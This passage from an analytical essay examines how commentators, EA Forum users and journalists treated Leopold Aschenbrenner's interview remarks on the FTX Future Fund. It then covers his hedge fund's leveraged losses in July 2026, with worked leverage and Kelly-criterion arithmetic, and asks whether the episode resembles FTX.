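The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the interview topic by topic on his Substack, thezvi. He left the biographical part until near the end, where he gave the Future Fund one short paragraph. It covers the plan for four people to give away billions, the fraud, the sudden collapse and the lesson about character. Mowshowitz left out Aschenbrenner's description of Bankman-Fried, their argument about biosecurity grants and the trouble the collapse caused grantees.

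He also gave no opinion on any of it, so he shouldn't be counted as a supporter or a critic of the FTX remarks. This silence is unusual for him. Just before this, he had answered a remark about academic economics with several paragraphs, and he argued at length with Aschenbrenner's views on China and on controlling AI. Readers who commented on the LessWrong copy of his review discussed immigration, electricity prices and whether an AI company could overthrow the US government.

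Tyler Cowen had praised Aschenbrenner's role when the Future Fund opened, but the post about the interview on his blog, Marginal Revolution, does not discuss the remarks. *Leopold Aschenbrenner on AGI, and security matters* has only links and an excerpt that a friend had sent in, because the writer had not yet heard the interview. In the excerpt, Aschenbrenner recalls Cowen advising him not to go to graduate school in economics. He began talking about the Future Fund about five minutes later in the interview.

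### Patel's own grant

The review is more useful on the $20,000 grant that Patel himself had received from the Future Fund. The grant came up about an hour and a half after the FTX passage, when Patel was explaining how close he had come to having to leave the United States at 21. Mowshowitz described it as one of several lucky events that helped Patel avoid becoming an ordinary programmer, and he was delighted that so little money had done so much: "Spending in the high leverage spots is so amazingly better."

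This is the closest thing to praise for the Future Fund in the early reactions, and it is a concrete example of Aschenbrenner's claim about helping people do "great things." But it is weak evidence about the grantmaking as a whole, because the Future Fund made hundreds of grants and people naturally remember the one that went to a podcaster who became famous. Other things also helped Patel, so he might have succeeded without the grant.

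The grant also matters for judging the interview, because Patel was questioning a former member of the team that had funded him. A listener who stopped after the FTX passage would not have known this. The two men also shared an office at some point, according to Fortune (2026). These ties may help explain why Patel asked only one question about warning signs and none about how the Future Fund had vetted its donor. An interviewer without them might have pressed harder. They don't make Aschenbrenner's answers less accurate, and most of his answers fit the record.

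### Did he represent the movement?

Users of the EA Forum brought up FTX in late 2024, but for a different reason. A congressional commission had recommended a huge government programme to build AGI ahead of China, and some users feared that Aschenbrenner's essays had helped persuade it. One user searched the commission's report and did not find his name, though the essays may still have influenced it. The others mostly argued about whether EA was responsible for him.

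One user listed evidence for and against calling Aschenbrenner an EA. He had worked at the Global Priorities Institute and the Future Fund, had once identified with EA, and still thought controlling AI was one of the world's most important problems. But he had since worked at OpenAI and started an investment firm, many people in EA disagreed with his essays, and the user could not recall him describing himself as a member recently. Another user thought anyone who had helped run the Future Fund was clearly an EA, or at most had only just stopped being one, but added that this did not make the movement responsible for everything he did. The first user replied that many people had turned away from EA after FTX collapsed, and that Aschenbrenner might be one of them.

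His old job is good evidence that he belonged to the EA movement in 2022, but much weaker evidence that he still did in 2024. The interview did not settle the question, because he left EA out of his account of the Future Fund. By 2025, a former EA strategist had told Fortune that many in the movement were "annoyed with him" for promoting a race to build AGI. Others who worried about AI thought he had sold out. These complaints were about his essays and his business, and the people Fortune quoted did not connect them with FTX.

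Only one commenter in the EA Forum discussion tied the scandal to the interview itself. The commenter thought the movement should gently discourage people "implicated" in a huge scandal from going on popular podcasts to talk almost gleefully about a coming world war, especially if they stood to profit from it. The commenter had shown the interview to their father, who was about 60 and had some sympathy for EA. He found Aschenbrenner very strange, though not because of Aschenbrenner's ideas.

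"Implicated" is unfair to Aschenbrenner, since nobody has produced evidence that he knew about the fraud. The worry about appearances was more reasonable, but even this commenter did not discuss what Aschenbrenner had said about Bankman-Fried. After pushback, they withdrew about a fifth of their comment but kept the main point, that a movement should not choose its public figures for their cleverness.

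### How journalists used the passage

Fortune profiled Aschenbrenner in October 2025. He declined to comment, so the magazine relied on the Patel interview to describe how he felt about the collapse. It quoted him as saying that the team was tiny, that "it was all gone and associated with a giant fraud", and that this was "incredibly tough".

Fortune quoted him accurately but used only the last part of his answer, about his own lost work. He had talked about FTX's customers and the grantees first, so the selection made him sound more concerned with himself than he had been. Fortune also left out his lesson about character. The profile presents the collapse mainly as a setback before his quick recovery, since he was at OpenAI a few months later.

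Later articles mostly mention the Future Fund as a biographical detail. In March 2026, when his investments were doing well, *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) introduced him as a former OpenAI researcher and a "onetime member" of the Future Fund's team.

The Decoder, a news site about AI, later wrote that Aschenbrenner had left the Future Fund "before the implosion". This is technically true, but he resigned only the day before the bankruptcy filing, in response to the collapse. Readers of the article could easily conclude that he had left early, perhaps because he had noticed something wrong, which is the opposite of what he told Patel.

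### The losses of July 2026

His hedge fund gave people a new reason to bring up FTX. It bet both borrowed money and its investors' money on companies that stood to gain from AI. It did extremely well at first. According to CNBC figures cited by The Decoder, its assets peaked at $45 billion, when it had eight employees, four of them on the investment side.

Borrowing makes both gains and losses larger. Suppose an investor has $100, borrows another $200 and buys $300 of shares. If the shares fall by 22%, the investor loses $66, about two thirds of the original $100. The remaining shares are worth $234, but the debt is still $200. The lender usually then makes a margin call, demanding more cash or a sale, because a further fall of 15% would leave the shares worth less than the loan. The investor then has to sell at a bad time, even if the shares later recover.

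Something like this happened to Aschenbrenner in July. AI shares fell, the lenders made margin calls, and his hedge fund sold most of its publicly traded investments to Citadel, Ken Griffin's firm. NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* reported that the fund's assets had dropped from $45 billion to $10 billion and that it had lost about 67% in the month. A 67% loss on $45 billion would leave about $15 billion, so the $45 billion may include borrowed money or date from an earlier peak.

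He was still ahead for the year. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, gave figures from a letter he sent to investors in November: a loss of 65% after fees in the third quarter, but a gain of 88.5% from January to September. Together these imply that he had multiplied his investors' money more than fivefold by the end of June. The result for each investor therefore depended heavily on when they had joined:

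| | $1 invested at the start of January | $1 invested at the end of June |
|---|---|---|
| End of June | $5.39 | $1.00 |
| End of July | $1.78 | $0.33 |
| End of September | $1.89 | $0.35 |

(The values are approximate and worked out from the reported returns.)

Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors soon after the crash. "I take full responsibility for these events," he told them, according to Fortune, and he offered them individual phone calls. He said his hedge fund would not shut down.

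### The argument on the EA Forum

A user called huw thought that EA should have learned from FTX to be wary of people like Aschenbrenner. He argued that a very confident but inexperienced person is much more likely to be merely inexperienced than to be a prodigy. He thought it was crazy to let a 24-year-old with no record in finance manage $50 billion, and very different from letting him run a small charity. He was worried about the next such person, at a time when he expected a lot of new money to enter the movement, and did not accuse Aschenbrenner of bad faith. In a postscript he pointed out that Aschenbrenner's CV also included the Future Fund.

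Several people replied that nobody had put Aschenbrenner in charge of $50 billion. He had founded his hedge fund himself and raised $100–200 million, mostly from investors outside EA, and it had grown so large mainly because of its returns. Its first investors, according to Fortune, included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. One person replied that for people this rich, the investment might have been a small part of a sensible portfolio. Huw answered that even $100 million was too much to trust a beginner with.

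Others pointed out that Aschenbrenner worked with Carl Shulman, the director of research, who had once worked at the investor Peter Thiel's hedge fund. They also said that early investors were still well ahead. Huw replied that AI shares had risen almost without a break since ChatGPT came out, so anyone who borrowed heavily to buy them would have looked brilliant until the first serious fall. He also argued that a hedge fund is supposed to protect itself against surprises, but other users corrected him, saying that many hedge funds make large one-way bets and that their investors know it.

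Huw was right that the returns proved little about Aschenbrenner's skill. An investor can hardly make more than 400% in six months without taking enormous risks, so the gain should have been a warning. Aschenbrenner had told Patel that people give successful chief executives a pass, and his own success seems to have made people trust him more. In early 2025, when a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek frightened investors, a large technology fund reportedly kept its shares after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine".

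Some people were cautious before the losses, so not all of the criticism was hindsight. Mowshowitz wrote in June 2024 that investors who borrowed heavily would be exposed to bad timing even if they were right about AI, and that he usually preferred to borrow less. In Fortune's October 2025 profile, a former OpenAI colleague said they would not invest with someone so young without "really strong governance in place".

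### Was it another FTX?

One EA Forum user thought the losses had nothing to do with FTX and held no lesson for the movement. As far as honesty goes, that seems right on present evidence. Bankman-Fried secretly spent money that customers were only keeping on his exchange. Aschenbrenner's investors gave him their money to bet on AI, and he lost much of it doing that. Another user suggested that some of them may not have understood how much he was borrowing, but nobody has shown that he lied to them.

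A large loss on borrowed money can also involve fraud. Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021, had borrowed heavily to buy shares, and a jury later convicted its founder of deceiving the banks that lent to it. Whether Aschenbrenner's case involved fraud depends on what he told his investors and lenders, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, may be able to establish. Landymore (2026), in *Feds Investigating Wall Street Bro After His AI Hedge Fund Imploded Spectacularly*, reported on 25 August that the agency was investigating his fund's near-collapse. Regulators often look into losses of this size, so the inquiry does not show that he did anything wrong. If the SEC concluded that he had misled people, the comparison with FTX would become much stronger.

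The two men's appetite for risk is a better basis for comparison. Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, joked to The Free Press that the lesson was "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly criterion is a formula for how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet so that it grows as fast as possible in the long run. The Free Press took the phrase to mean chasing the highest return with no regard for losses, but the formula is more careful than that. For an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, it recommends staking only 2% of one's money:

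stake = chance of winning − chance of losing = 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02

That is much more cautious than Bankman-Fried's readiness to stake everything on such odds. But under the standard simplified model, an investor who follows a full Kelly strategy perfectly still has about a one in three chance of falling to a third of their starting money at some point. Someone who overestimates their odds will stake too much and do worse. Nobody outside his hedge fund knows whether Aschenbrenner used the formula, but an investor can lose two thirds of their money without being dishonest, or even sharing Bankman-Fried's willingness to risk everything.

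Aschenbrenner told Patel in 2024 that it was important not to blow up, according to Mowshowitz's summary. In the November 2026 letter, which Dina quotes from the Wall Street Journal, he promised investors, "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never". By "existential risk" he meant anything that could destroy his hedge fund. The fund had come close to that in July, despite his stated aim of avoiding ruin.

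huw's comparison is strongest on this point. Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was far better run than FTX, as far as anyone can tell, and its lenders forced it to sell while it still had billions left. But it had grown to $45 billion with only eight employees, and he said he was hiring an experienced chief risk officer only after the crash. He also stopped borrowing and suspended his bets against falling shares. Better controls might have made him do some of this before July, whatever anyone thought of his character.
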